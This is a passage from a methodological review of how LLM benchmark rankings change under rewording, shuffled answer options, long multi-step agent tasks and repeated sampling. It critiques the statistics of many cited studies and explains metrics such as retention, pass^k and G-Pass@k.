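The problem persists for some languages, even in larger and newer models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent texts through a series of languages and back to English. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 with languages that have plenty of training data, but below 50 with languages that have little. They did not repeat the trip, so the scores measure loss in a single pass.

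Their study also shows that the choice of accuracy test matters. They compared several scores for six versions of open models with users' ratings of the models' answers in seven languages. Round-trip translation gave almost the same order as the users' ratings (a Spearman correlation of 0.94), while accuracy on translated mathematics problems had no clear relation to those ratings (−0.09). Mathematical accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to how well these models preserved a text's meaning.

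### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which every step is equally hard. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The model doesn't need to make a plan or use outside knowledge.

The seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Larger models generally lasted longer, but first-turn scores could not have shown this because they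 were already near the maximum.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues checked whether each new addition was right given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count again. They then rewrote the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. Any decline with a fully correct history must come from the length of the conversation, and any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes.

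Accuracy fell as the history got longer and as it contained more mistakes. The effect of length was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But they still made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on the first turn but differ widely in accuracy later, because one copies the pattern of its own errors and the other works out each answer afresh.

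Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked similar. That estimate is much less certain than the controlled result because they had to decide by reading which mistakes had led to others.

#### Does a shorter history help?

Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns helped, as it should if a model copies its own earlier mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports the opposite for nine models on three kinds of puzzle, such as tracking account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model saw the full history and by about 50% when it saw a shortened one.

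The two results may be compatible. In the running-total task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so dropping older turns removes only clutter and mistakes. In the puzzles, the shortened history may have left out something useful, which would be a loss of information in the channel. When the models received all the steps in a single prompt, the odds fell by about 33% per doubling, close to the figure for the full history. Having many turns therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the decline, although earlier steps can also mislead a model within one long answer.

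The same paper includes a test in which an agent follows a hidden chain of links, one tool call at a time. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, so 21 of the 36 pairs of models were tied at that length. With 16 links, those seven scored between 0% and 33%. Qwen2.5-7B came last of the seven with four links and first with 16, but the percentages appear to come from about 15 runs each, which is too few to establish such an order. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. For example, it gives an average success rate of 61% per step, which would mean about 2% over eight steps, but projects 42%.

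### When longer tasks are also harder

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on a wider range of work, with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. A quarter of the tasks would take a person up to 5 minutes, a quarter 5 to 30 minutes, a quarter 30 minutes to two hours, and a quarter longer than that. Each model tried each task three times with a standard agent program and three times with one that let it keep notes, which gave 23,392 completed runs. With the standard program, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the successively longer ones.

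They call this relation a reliability decay curve. They define it by pass^k but plot pass@1, so the changes in ranking they describe are between single-attempt accuracy on short tasks and single-attempt accuracy on long ones.

The paper's two tables of these accuracies are inconsistent. In one, 8 of the 45 pairs of models (18%) change order between the shortest and longest tasks, and three more are tied at one of those lengths. In the other, only 4 pairs (9%) change order, and one more is tied. Khanal and colleagues emphasise GLM-4.5 Air's fall from first place to fourth, but this appears only in the first table. In the second, the model is fourth at both lengths. Even in the first table, the top four models were within two points of each other on short tasks, with margins of error of four to five points.

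The clearest reversal appears in both tables. Qwen3 30B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks (75.8% vs. 74.7%) but much lower on the longest (34.3% vs. 54.5%). Mistral Small 3.2 also overtook Qwen3 30B by a wide margin.

#### Differences between kinds of work

Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. For example, an agent asked to fix a slow database query earned a quarter of the credit for finding the cause and more for fixing it. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. It fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

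The best model also depended on the kind of work. On tasks longer than half an hour, Mistral Small 3.2 succeeded in 69.7% of software runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 12.1%. In web research, Llama succeeded in 68.2% of runs and Mistral in 45.5%. These differences are larger than most of the changes between short and long tasks, but they are not visible in an overall ranking.

#### Two measures that are easy to misread

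The variance amplification factor divides the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. It was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest, and Khanal and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of capability. But most of this pattern follows from the average success rates. The variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), peaks at 50%, so a falling success rate raises the variance for strong models and lowers it for weak ones. This formula alone gives 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, whose success rate went from 72.7% to 48.8%, and 2.35 for GLM-4.5 Air. The paper reports 1.26 and 2.37.

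Another measure is meant to detect a "meltdown", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The criterion is a sudden increase in the variety of the agent's last five tool calls, which must include at least four different tools. DeepSeek V3 met it in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, despite being among the best models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead to meltdowns. But an agent that searches, reads, writes and runs a test in quick succession would also meet the criterion, while one that kept repeating the same call would not. The measure may therefore count a good deal of normal work as meltdowns.

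#### What the decline can be blamed on

Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, because one mistake leads to another. They assume that each group of tasks is twice as long as the one before, so if errors were independent, the success rate on the third group would equal the rate on the first raised to the fourth power. Only two of the ten models did worse than this prediction. Human working time also differs between the groups by much more than a factor of two, so the prediction should have been even lower.

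The tasks in each group are different. A short software task might involve one faulty function, while a very long one might involve moving a whole project to a new version of Python. Human time is a poor measure of the number of steps, since some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. The runs also had limits on steps and text, which long tasks are more likely to reach. The study shows that these models do worse on longer projects, but it cannot separate the effect of accumulated errors from the effect of harder work.

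*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It had 15 models build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages, with each model extending its own earlier code in a new session. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. Ignoring tests of features from earlier stages raised this to 28.1%. So at about half of the stages where GPT 5.5 passed the tests of new features, it failed a test of an earlier feature, because of either an old fault or a newly broken feature. The two ways of scoring put the models in a similar order, with 8 of 105 pairs reversed.

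Across all models, the share of stages that passed the main tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a project to 35.5% at the end. Later stages require new and often more complicated features, so this decline again mixes difficulty with the effects of earlier work. Even the more lenient score depends on code the model wrote in earlier stages. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to replace that code with a correct solution between stages because they wanted early design decisions to have consequences. Running each stage on both the model's own code and a correct solution would show how much of the decline comes from those decisions and how much from harder requests.

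## Experiments that change the wording or form of a question once

In the loops and long tasks of the last two sections, an early mistake could spoil later work. Most robustness studies use a simpler design that rules this out by giving the model each variant of a question in a fresh prompt. Evaluators take an existing benchmark, rewrite each question in one or more ways that should not change the answer, and compare the same models' scores and ranks on the original questions and the variants.

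Most of these studies rank models by their total accuracy on the variants. Total accuracy is neither a sustained score nor a measure of retention, because newly correct answers can offset lost ones.

### Moving the answer options

In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options for 11 older models (the experiment with a tau of 0.564). Yi-6b moved furthest, from third place to ninth. Before shuffling, they edited by hand any question with an option such as "both A and B". They shuffled options in only three of MMLU's 57 subjects, so sampling error may explain part of the change in ranking.

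They also put the right answer in the same position for all 14,042 questions in the exam. With the answer always at A, Llama2-7b went from last place (41.8%) to first (66.4%), and 15 of the 55 pairs (27%) changed order. With the answer always at D, Llama2-7b lost 18 points, but only four pairs changed order. The standard error of a score on that many questions is less than half a point, so sampling error cannot explain shifts of this size. A model that favours A scores higher when A is always correct, so these reversals reflect answering habits more than knowledge.

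Smaller edits had little effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues left the subject's name out of the instructions, or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", tau stayed above 0.9. With 11 models, that means at most two pairs of models switched order.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes of vocabulary and changes of grammar separately. They ran 23 models on MMLU, on reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, and on AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions whose answers a language model marks out of 50. A language model produced two sets of variants. In one, it replaced words with synonyms. In the other, it kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

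| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 15,858 | 1,000 | 135 |
| Average loss, synonyms | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.3 of 50 points |
| Average loss, sentence structure | 1.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.5 of 50 points |
| Kendall's tau, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's tau, sentence structure | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Large drops in score did not coincide with large changes in rank. Substituting synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU, but only two of the 253 pairs of models changed order, because most models lost similar amounts and their original scores ranged from 13% to 86%. On SQuAD, changing the sentence structure lowered scores less than substituting synonyms did, but it reversed about 6.5% of pairs, compared with 3.5% for synonyms.

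Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle on complex tasks. Chance is a simpler explanation that also fits their results, since the order of the models was least stable on the two benchmarks with far fewer questions. With synonyms, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD, and with new sentence structures, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th. But scores in the middle of the table were very close. On a version of the SQuAD score that gives partial credit for answers with a similar meaning, GPT-4.1-Nano was 12th but scored only half a point less than the model in 8th.

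The models answered the same questions in both versions, with random sampling turned off. Rerunning either version would therefore have given almost the same order, so the new wording probably caused these reversals. Different synonyms, or another thousand questions, might reverse different pairs of models.

On MMLU, larger models lost more points (the correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its loss was 0.84), whereas on SQuAD and AMEGA they lost fewer. The MMLU result depends partly on weak models that could not lose many points, since guessing gives 25% on this exam and the two weakest models began with 13.3% and 25.7%. If losses are measured as a share of each model's original points above 25%, a calculation that is not in the paper, the strongest models were steadier. The three most accurate models lost about 15–16% of those points, while the eight models that began between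 57% and 70% lost 17–24%.

Weak models may also have helped keep the ranking stable in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which used five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. Six of its 34 models had almost identical scores, at guessing level, on all six benchmarks. They may have picked the same option every time, in which case rewording the questions could not have changed their scores.

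*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several versions of the same prompt. Some models moved by as many as seven places in the ranking by overall score, and ten in the ranking by one of its parts. But a typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model several places.

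Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. If two neighbours among eight models swap places, the ranking changes but only one of 28 pairs reverses, so the figure is compatible with a high tau. It cannot be the share of pairs that reversed, since even a random order would reverse only half of them on average. The team ran each condition only once and acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

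### Gains that hide losses

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) shows how a total can conceal changes in individual answers. Aditi gave two small open models the code for part of a computer chip and asked them to write an assertion for each assignment in the code, formally stating the conditions under which the assignment takes place. Aditi then reversed the order of some conditions, renamed the variables or added redundant parentheses, none of which changes the logic.

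DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7% when neutral names such as id_000 replaced the original ones. The following table shows the results for its 295 assertions.

| | Correct after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 128 | 31 | 159 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 76 | 136 |
| Total | 188 | 107 | 295 |

Aditi defines conditional robustness as the share of originally correct items that stay correct, which is the same measure as retention. Here it is 128/159, or 80.5%. The model lost almost a fifth of its originally correct answers even though its accuracy rose by ten points. The flip rate, which counts changes in both directions, is (31 + 60)/295, or 30.8%.

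The choice of score also affects the comparison between the two models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy went from 69.8% to 68.8%, with 21 losses and 18 gains, and its lead over DeepSeek shrank from 16 points to 5. But if we count only the items that a model solved both times, Qwen led by 19 points, 62.7% to 43.4%. Qwen also had higher retention under all three changes.

The sample was only 40 programs, and for five of the six combinations of model and program change, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy includes zero. These five include DeepSeek's gain from renaming, with an interval from −2.5 to +21.6 points. The evidence that the models lost earlier successes is firmer, since this happened in all six combinations, at rates from 9.7% to 27.0%.

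### Rankings that depend on the kind of change

Evaluators often average over several kinds of rewording, which can hide opposite weaknesses. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, then reworded the statements in up to eight ways. One rewording reversed a comparison, so that √x ≥ 0 became 0 ≤ √x, and another replaced a term such as "prime" with its definition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons, while GPT-4o failed none. When terms were replaced with definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet failed 6%.

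These percentages are based on very few answers. The published totals imply that the first set of 50 theorems yielded only 12 reversed comparisons and 50 definitions. Sonnet therefore made two mistakes on the comparisons, while GPT-4o made none. On the definitions, Sonnet made three and GPT-4o made five. With 103 theorems, tau between the rankings for two kinds of rewording ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the lowest values, because the smallest groups still had only 24 and 26 items.

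*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested four models on 4,473 variants of 100 primary-school maths problems, each assigned one of five severity levels. For most kinds of change, the level depended on how much of the text differed from the original. When results were averaged over all kinds of change, the models kept their original order from level 1 to level 4.

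At level 5, accuracy fell to 65% for o4-mini and to between 41% and 46% for the others. Much of this drop came from questions with an impossible premise, where the right response was to point out the problem instead of giving a number. That is a different task, so the drop does not measure how heavier rewording affects accuracy on answerable questions.

The table shows results for some of the changes that kept the answer the same. The scores are accuracies that give more weight to variants with more altered text.

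| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrases | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Spelling and typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

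The two most accurate models stayed in first and second place throughout. But Phi-4-mini, which began 17 points behind GPT-4o mini, led it by 13 points when the problems contained extra background and by 5 points when they contained irrelevant sentences. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models near 70% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The 13-point lead is well above that, but the 5-point lead could easily be noise. So a model can lose a large lead under one kind of change even though the average ranking holds.

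Like Fang and colleagues, who attacked EvaLooop's models from outside the loop, Romanou and colleagues found that different models had different weaknesses. On multiple-choice tests, padding the prompt with characters such as spaces and quotation marks lowered GPT-5's score by at most 0.8 points on average, while paraphrasing lowered it by 5.7. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points from padding and none from paraphrasing. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have lost less in normal use.

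### Steadiness on questions that models already solve

Thomas and Thomas also compared retention on the 43 theorems that all nine models solved in their original form. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for two of them (4.7%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 18 (41.9%). In a larger set of 84 theorems, the rates were 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Haiku. DeepSeek V3 tied for the highest overall accuracy of the nine models, and Haiku had the lowest.

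Random variation does not explain Haiku's failures. Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers to every item and found that Haiku reliably failed at least one rewording for 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 10.6% for Sonnet. Apart from DeepSeek V3 at 4.0%, the other models had rates between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank.

Across the nine models, accuracy on the original theorems had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the share of theorems a model got right in every wording (a sustained score). Accuracy had a correlation of −0.57 with the rate of lost theorems. More accurate models thus tended to be steadier, but with only nine models, a correlation of −0.57 is not significantly different from zero.

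Caspar Oesterheld found a weak relation in a larger group of 32 models, which scored critiques in philosophy and similar subjects. He compared each model's average scores for 398 critiques and for rewrites of them that he had approved by hand. He took 20 to 40 samples of each and corrected for the remaining random variation, so ordinary variation between runs should not explain the differences. Models that were worse at judging critiques also tended to be less consistent, but the correlation was only 0.38. It fell to 0.19 when he included one extremely inconsistent model, although the rank correlation stayed at about 0.35. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

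Stability can also vary between prompts for the same model. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical records. Larger models tended to be more accurate and more stable. But Llama 3 70B's answers changed much more often under some prompts than others, even when the prompts produced similar accuracy.

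They then ran two searches, one for prompts that improved accuracy alone and one for prompts that improved both accuracy and stability. In one task, the model had to decide whether a patient's record supported an instruction. Llama-4 Maverick changed its answer in 30.9% of cases with prompts from the first search and in 3.6% with prompts from the second, while its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. Because this flip rate only measures whether answers agree with each other, a model can lower it without answering correctly. On a yes-or-no question, 52.7% accuracy is not far from guessing, so the model may have become steadier partly by giving the same answer to most questions.

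### Whether the variants keep their meaning and difficulty

A lower score on reworded questions is evidence of instability only if the new questions are fair. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the synonym version of a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The phrases mean much the same, but only the first is the standard name of Maslow's theory, so someone who knew the theory by name could reasonably find the new question harder. On SQuAD, the synonym program had to leave the answer text unchanged, which may be one reason the models lost less there.

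Romanou and colleagues checked their variants more systematically. A language model examined 100 examples of each combination of benchmark and change. For the riskiest changes, such as typing errors and deleted words, three experts also checked 35 examples of each combination. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the new version kept all the crucial information. This check tested whether the questions were still answerable, but not whether they were equally difficult. Rewording can make questions easier. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may help other models by standardising the language, which could explain why paraphrasing did so little harm in most of their tests.

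Mathematical statements leave less room for loose synonyms. Thomas and Thomas found that seven of 15 rewordings of one kind were wrong. One original theorem was that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. In the rewording, the number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each of them, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The benchmark would have counted a model's correct rejection of this statement as a failure of stability.

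To find such errors with little effort, the researchers look for rewordings that most models fail after solving the original. They applied this method to MathCheck, another benchmark of reworded maths problems, and flagged four of its 129 groups of questions. Removing these four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. So few groups could change the ranking because the four models' scores were close, corresponding to 123, 122, 121 and 120 groups solved. GPT-4o had passed three of the flagged groups, and the other models had passed none.

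The method can also flag questions that are valid but difficult. In one of the four, the rewording changed half an hour a day to 30 minutes, and all four models failed to convert the units. Unless the new version had also left out a unit, the question was valid and should have stayed. The method also missed faulty rewordings when the models still gave the expected answer. For example, Thomas and Thomas found by hand that "four times as old as" had become "four times more than". Removing questions that most models fail favours the models that failed them, so the new MathCheck order is not necessarily more accurate than the old one.

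### Memorised originals

Benchmark questions often circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. If it learned the answer to a particular wording, it may fail when the wording changes. The original score then overstated its ability, and a lower rank on the variants corrects the accuracy ranking instead of revealing a separate lack of stability.

A drop in accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two models with about seven billion parameters did worse on paraphrased science questions, and treats both memorisation and brittleness as possible causes. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that Yi-6b had adapted too closely to the style of its benchmark, but they could not check because the model's training data was not public.

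Good performance on variants doesn't rule out memorisation either. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on rephrased test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three well-known benchmarks. Training on one version of a question can evidently help a model answer another.

Comparing several variants would help to separate memorisation from general sensitivity to wording. If a model has memorised the originals, its accuracy should drop between the original and any variant, but its answers should mostly agree across the variants. If it is sensitive to wording in general, its answers should differ as much between two variants as between a variant and the original. Gains also help to separate the two causes, because memorisation could explain some of the 31 assertions that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost when Aditi renamed the variables,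 but not the 60 that it gained.

Evaluators can also write new questions, which no model has seen in any form. If a model does equally well on new and old questions but loses accuracy when evaluators reword either kind, the loss comes from sensitivity to wording rather than from memorised answers.

### From one change to many

The share of correct answers a model keeps after one change to a question does not determine the share it keeps after several. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its correct answers under each of six rewordings. If it fails the same questions every time, 90% are still correct under all six. If its failures are independent, about 53% are, and if it never fails the same question twice, only 40% are. A study with one variant per question cannot distinguish these cases.

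Thomas and Thomas had about six rewordings per theorem, so they could test whether a model's failures on different rewordings were independent. They shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among all the items and recalculated the share of theorems with every version correct. The real shares were about nine points higher on average than the shuffled ones, so failures clustered on particular theorems. Multiplying the retention rates for single rewordings would therefore make the models look less stable than they were.

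Six separate rewordings of a question differ from a chain of six because each starts from the original. In a self-transformation loop, awkward phrases can build up, so a model that answers correctly after each separate change could still answer incorrectly after several combined.

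## Experiments that run the same or nearly the same question several times

Rerunning a question tests a narrower kind of stability than rewording it, because answers to an identical prompt differ mainly through random sampling. This stability matters most to developers who send a fixed prompt thousands of times and cannot check each answer.

### Five runs of 100 programming exercises

Zhou and colleagues chose the 100 newest free exercises on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data. Each of the 16 models attempted every exercise five times under each of two prompts, producing 16,000 programs. Both prompts asked for Python code only. The detailed prompt also told the model to read the constraints carefully and handle unusual inputs, while the minimal one left out most of this.

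The mean pass rate over the five runs estimates pass@1. The share of exercises that a model passed in all five runs estimates pass^5, a sustained score. Across the 32 combinations of model and prompt, the two scores had a correlation of 0.985. The all-five score was on average 10.9 points lower than the mean pass rate, with gaps ranging from 2.4 to 17.8 points.

The two scores also ranked the models similarly. Leaving ties aside, 2 of the 120 pairs of models changed order under the detailed prompt and 7 under the minimal one. No pair changed order under both. Models moved an average of 0.3 places under the detailed prompt and 1.0 under the minimal one, whereas a random order would have moved them 5.3 places.

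#### Two reversals under the detailed prompt

Two pairs of models changed order under the detailed prompt. Zhou and colleagues use one pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, to illustrate the changes in ranking. The other pair was Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Prompt | Mean pass rate | Passes two runs | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Detailed | 59.6% | 54.1% | 47.5% |
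| GPT-4.1-mini | Detailed | 58.4% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Minimal | 59.2% | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Minimal | 59.2% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detailed | 53.8% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detailed | 52.8% | 48.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Minimal | 48.2% | 40.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Minimal | 51.4% | 49.3% | 47.0% |

The column for two runs, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the paper's average variance for each model, because pass^2 is the mean pass rate minus that variance. The published variances appear to omit a correction factor of 5/4 in the paper's own formula, so the calculation restores it.

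GPT-4.1's score of 47.5% is impossible with 100 exercises but fits 47 out of 99. The model's pass rate and variance under the same prompt also fit a total of 99, so one exercise was probably missing. Whatever its result on that exercise, GPT-4.1 would still have trailed on the all-five score, but only by two or three exercises. That gap is smaller than the standard error of such a difference, which is about five points by Wang's rule of thumb. Under the minimal prompt, the two models tied on mean pass rate and GPT-4.1 led on the all-five score. The models therefore seem equally good on both measures.

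The other pair is more convincing. Under the detailed prompt, Sonnet trailed Gemini by 1 point on mean pass rate but led by 7 when all five runs had to pass. Under the minimal prompt, it led by 3 points on mean pass rate and by 14 when all five had to pass. Sonnet was therefore better at repeating its successes under both prompts, though a count of reversals would include only the first.

#### The two prompts as a baseline

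The two prompts are similar enough to serve as a rough test-retest check. Changing the prompt reversed the order of two pairs of models on mean pass rate and six pairs on the all-five score. Changing the score while keeping the prompt reversed two pairs under one prompt and seven under the other. Ranking these models by stability instead of accuracy therefore changed their order about as much as slightly rewording the prompt did.

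The all-five score is also noisier than the mean pass rate. A single failed run lowers the mean pass rate by 0.2 points but can lower the all-five score by 1 point. When the prompt changed, the all-five score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 75% to 69%, while its mean pass rate fell only from 86.2% to 85.6%. Zhou and colleagues found that the prompt made no significant difference to any model's all-five score, though they note that 100 exercises are too few to detect a small difference.

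They set the sampling temperature to a fairly low 0.3 for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't let users choose it. They warn that o4-mini might have been almost deterministic, which would make it look reliable for the wrong reason. But its all-five score was 11 points below its mean pass rate under one prompt and 17 points below under the other, so its results did vary between runs.

Wrong answers made up about 58% of failures and programs that ran too slowly made up another 27%, so some of this variation may not come from misunderstanding the exercise. A model may find a workable method every time but write it efficiently enough only in some runs.

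### Why two scores from the same runs correlate

Zhou and colleagues expected a high correlation because both scores are calculated from the same successes and failures. Like other sustained scores, the all-five score is accuracy times retention. Retention here is the share of successful runs that come from exercises the model passed every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's retention under the detailed prompt was 36.0/53.8, or 67%, so when one of its programs passed, there was a one-in-three chance that the model had failed the same exercise in at least one other run.

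In proportional terms, accuracy varied between models four to five times as much as retention did under either prompt. Under the detailed prompt, mean pass rates ranged from 31% to 86%, while retention ranged from 67% to 93%. Given that difference and the assumptions used earlier for sustained scores, the all-five score should reverse only about 7% or 8% of pairs even if accuracy and retention were unrelated. The actual figures were 2% and 6%. A correlation of 0.985 is therefore almost no evidence that more accurate models are better at repeating their successes.

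Comparing accuracy directly with retention gives a very different result, with a rank correlation of 0.17 under the detailed prompt and 0.03 under the minimal one. With 16 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Qwen-Turbo had the highest retention under the detailed prompt (93%) but the second-lowest mean pass rate (34%).

As in loops, this comparison is probably unfair to the stronger models, because their successes include more of the hard exercises. On average, the models passed 91% of runs on easy exercises, 62% on medium ones and 34% on hard ones.

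#### A high correlation with a large gap

Two scores can be perfectly correlated and still be far apart. If every model's all-five score had been exactly 20 points below its mean pass rate, the correlation would have been perfect, but a model with a mean pass rate of 80% would have solved only 60% of the exercises every time.

The mean pass rate and the all-five score have a correlation of 0.985, and a line fitted to these results predicts the all-five score from the mean pass rate with a typical error of about three points. That is fairly accurate, but an evaluator has to measure both scores for many models before fitting the line, and the line may differ for other tasks or temperatures.

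Zhou and colleagues used such a line to test whether reasoning models are steadier than other models of similar accuracy. They fitted the gap between the two scores against mean pass rate and checked which models had smaller gaps than the line predicted. On average, both kinds of model lay almost exactly on the line. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 4.4 points smaller than predicted, but the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on was 3.0 points larger. The study included only four reasoning models, so a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

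The gap has to shrink to zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a straight line is an imperfect baseline for this test and may make DeepSeek-R1, with a pass rate of 84%, look steadier than it is. But DeepSeek-R1 also had the second-highest retention under one prompt and the third-highest under the other, so its good result does not depend only on the choice of baseline.

### Requiring most attempts to succeed

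Pass^5 treats a model that passes four runs out of five the same as one that fails all five. G-Pass@k, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by letting the evaluator choose how many of the k attempts must succeed. If the required share is τ, and a model has solved a task in c of n runs, then:

G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), with j running from τk, rounded up, to k.

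This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which at least τk succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k and pass^k are its two extremes.

Suppose a model solves a task in 12 of 16 runs, and the evaluator looks at every possible group of four runs. At least one run succeeds in more than 99.9% of the groups, at least two in 97%, at least three in 76%, and all four in 27%. The same results can therefore look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on how many of the four runs must succeed.

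The ranking of two models can also depend on how many attempts must succeed. Suppose model A solves every task with probability 0.75 on each independent attempt, while model B solves the same 60% of tasks every time and never solves the rest. If at least three of four attempts must succeed, A scores 74% on average and B scores 60%. If all four must succeed, A's average falls to 32% and B ranks first, still at 60%.

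Liu and colleagues also define mG-Pass@k, which averages G-Pass@k over thresholds above one half. For k = 4, this is the mean of the scores for three and four successes, which is 53% for A and 60% for B. A single number makes ranking easier, but it does not show that each model is better for some users. A developer who accepts an answer only if at least three of four attempts agree should prefer A, if wrong answers rarely agree. Someone who acts on every answer without checking may prefer B, particularly if they can learn which tasks B cannot do.

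### Four related questions and 16 answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs with small changes to the question. Its benchmark has 544 short text and image prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

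The main score, family pass^4, requires 16 correct answers per family. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each. The researchers sampled every prompt six times. If they used the standard estimator for pass^k, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would reduce its credit to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at that prompt exclude the wrong answer.

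The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their family scores, a stricter measure, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points compared with about two for single-attempt accuracy. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference between two such models on 136 families is about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

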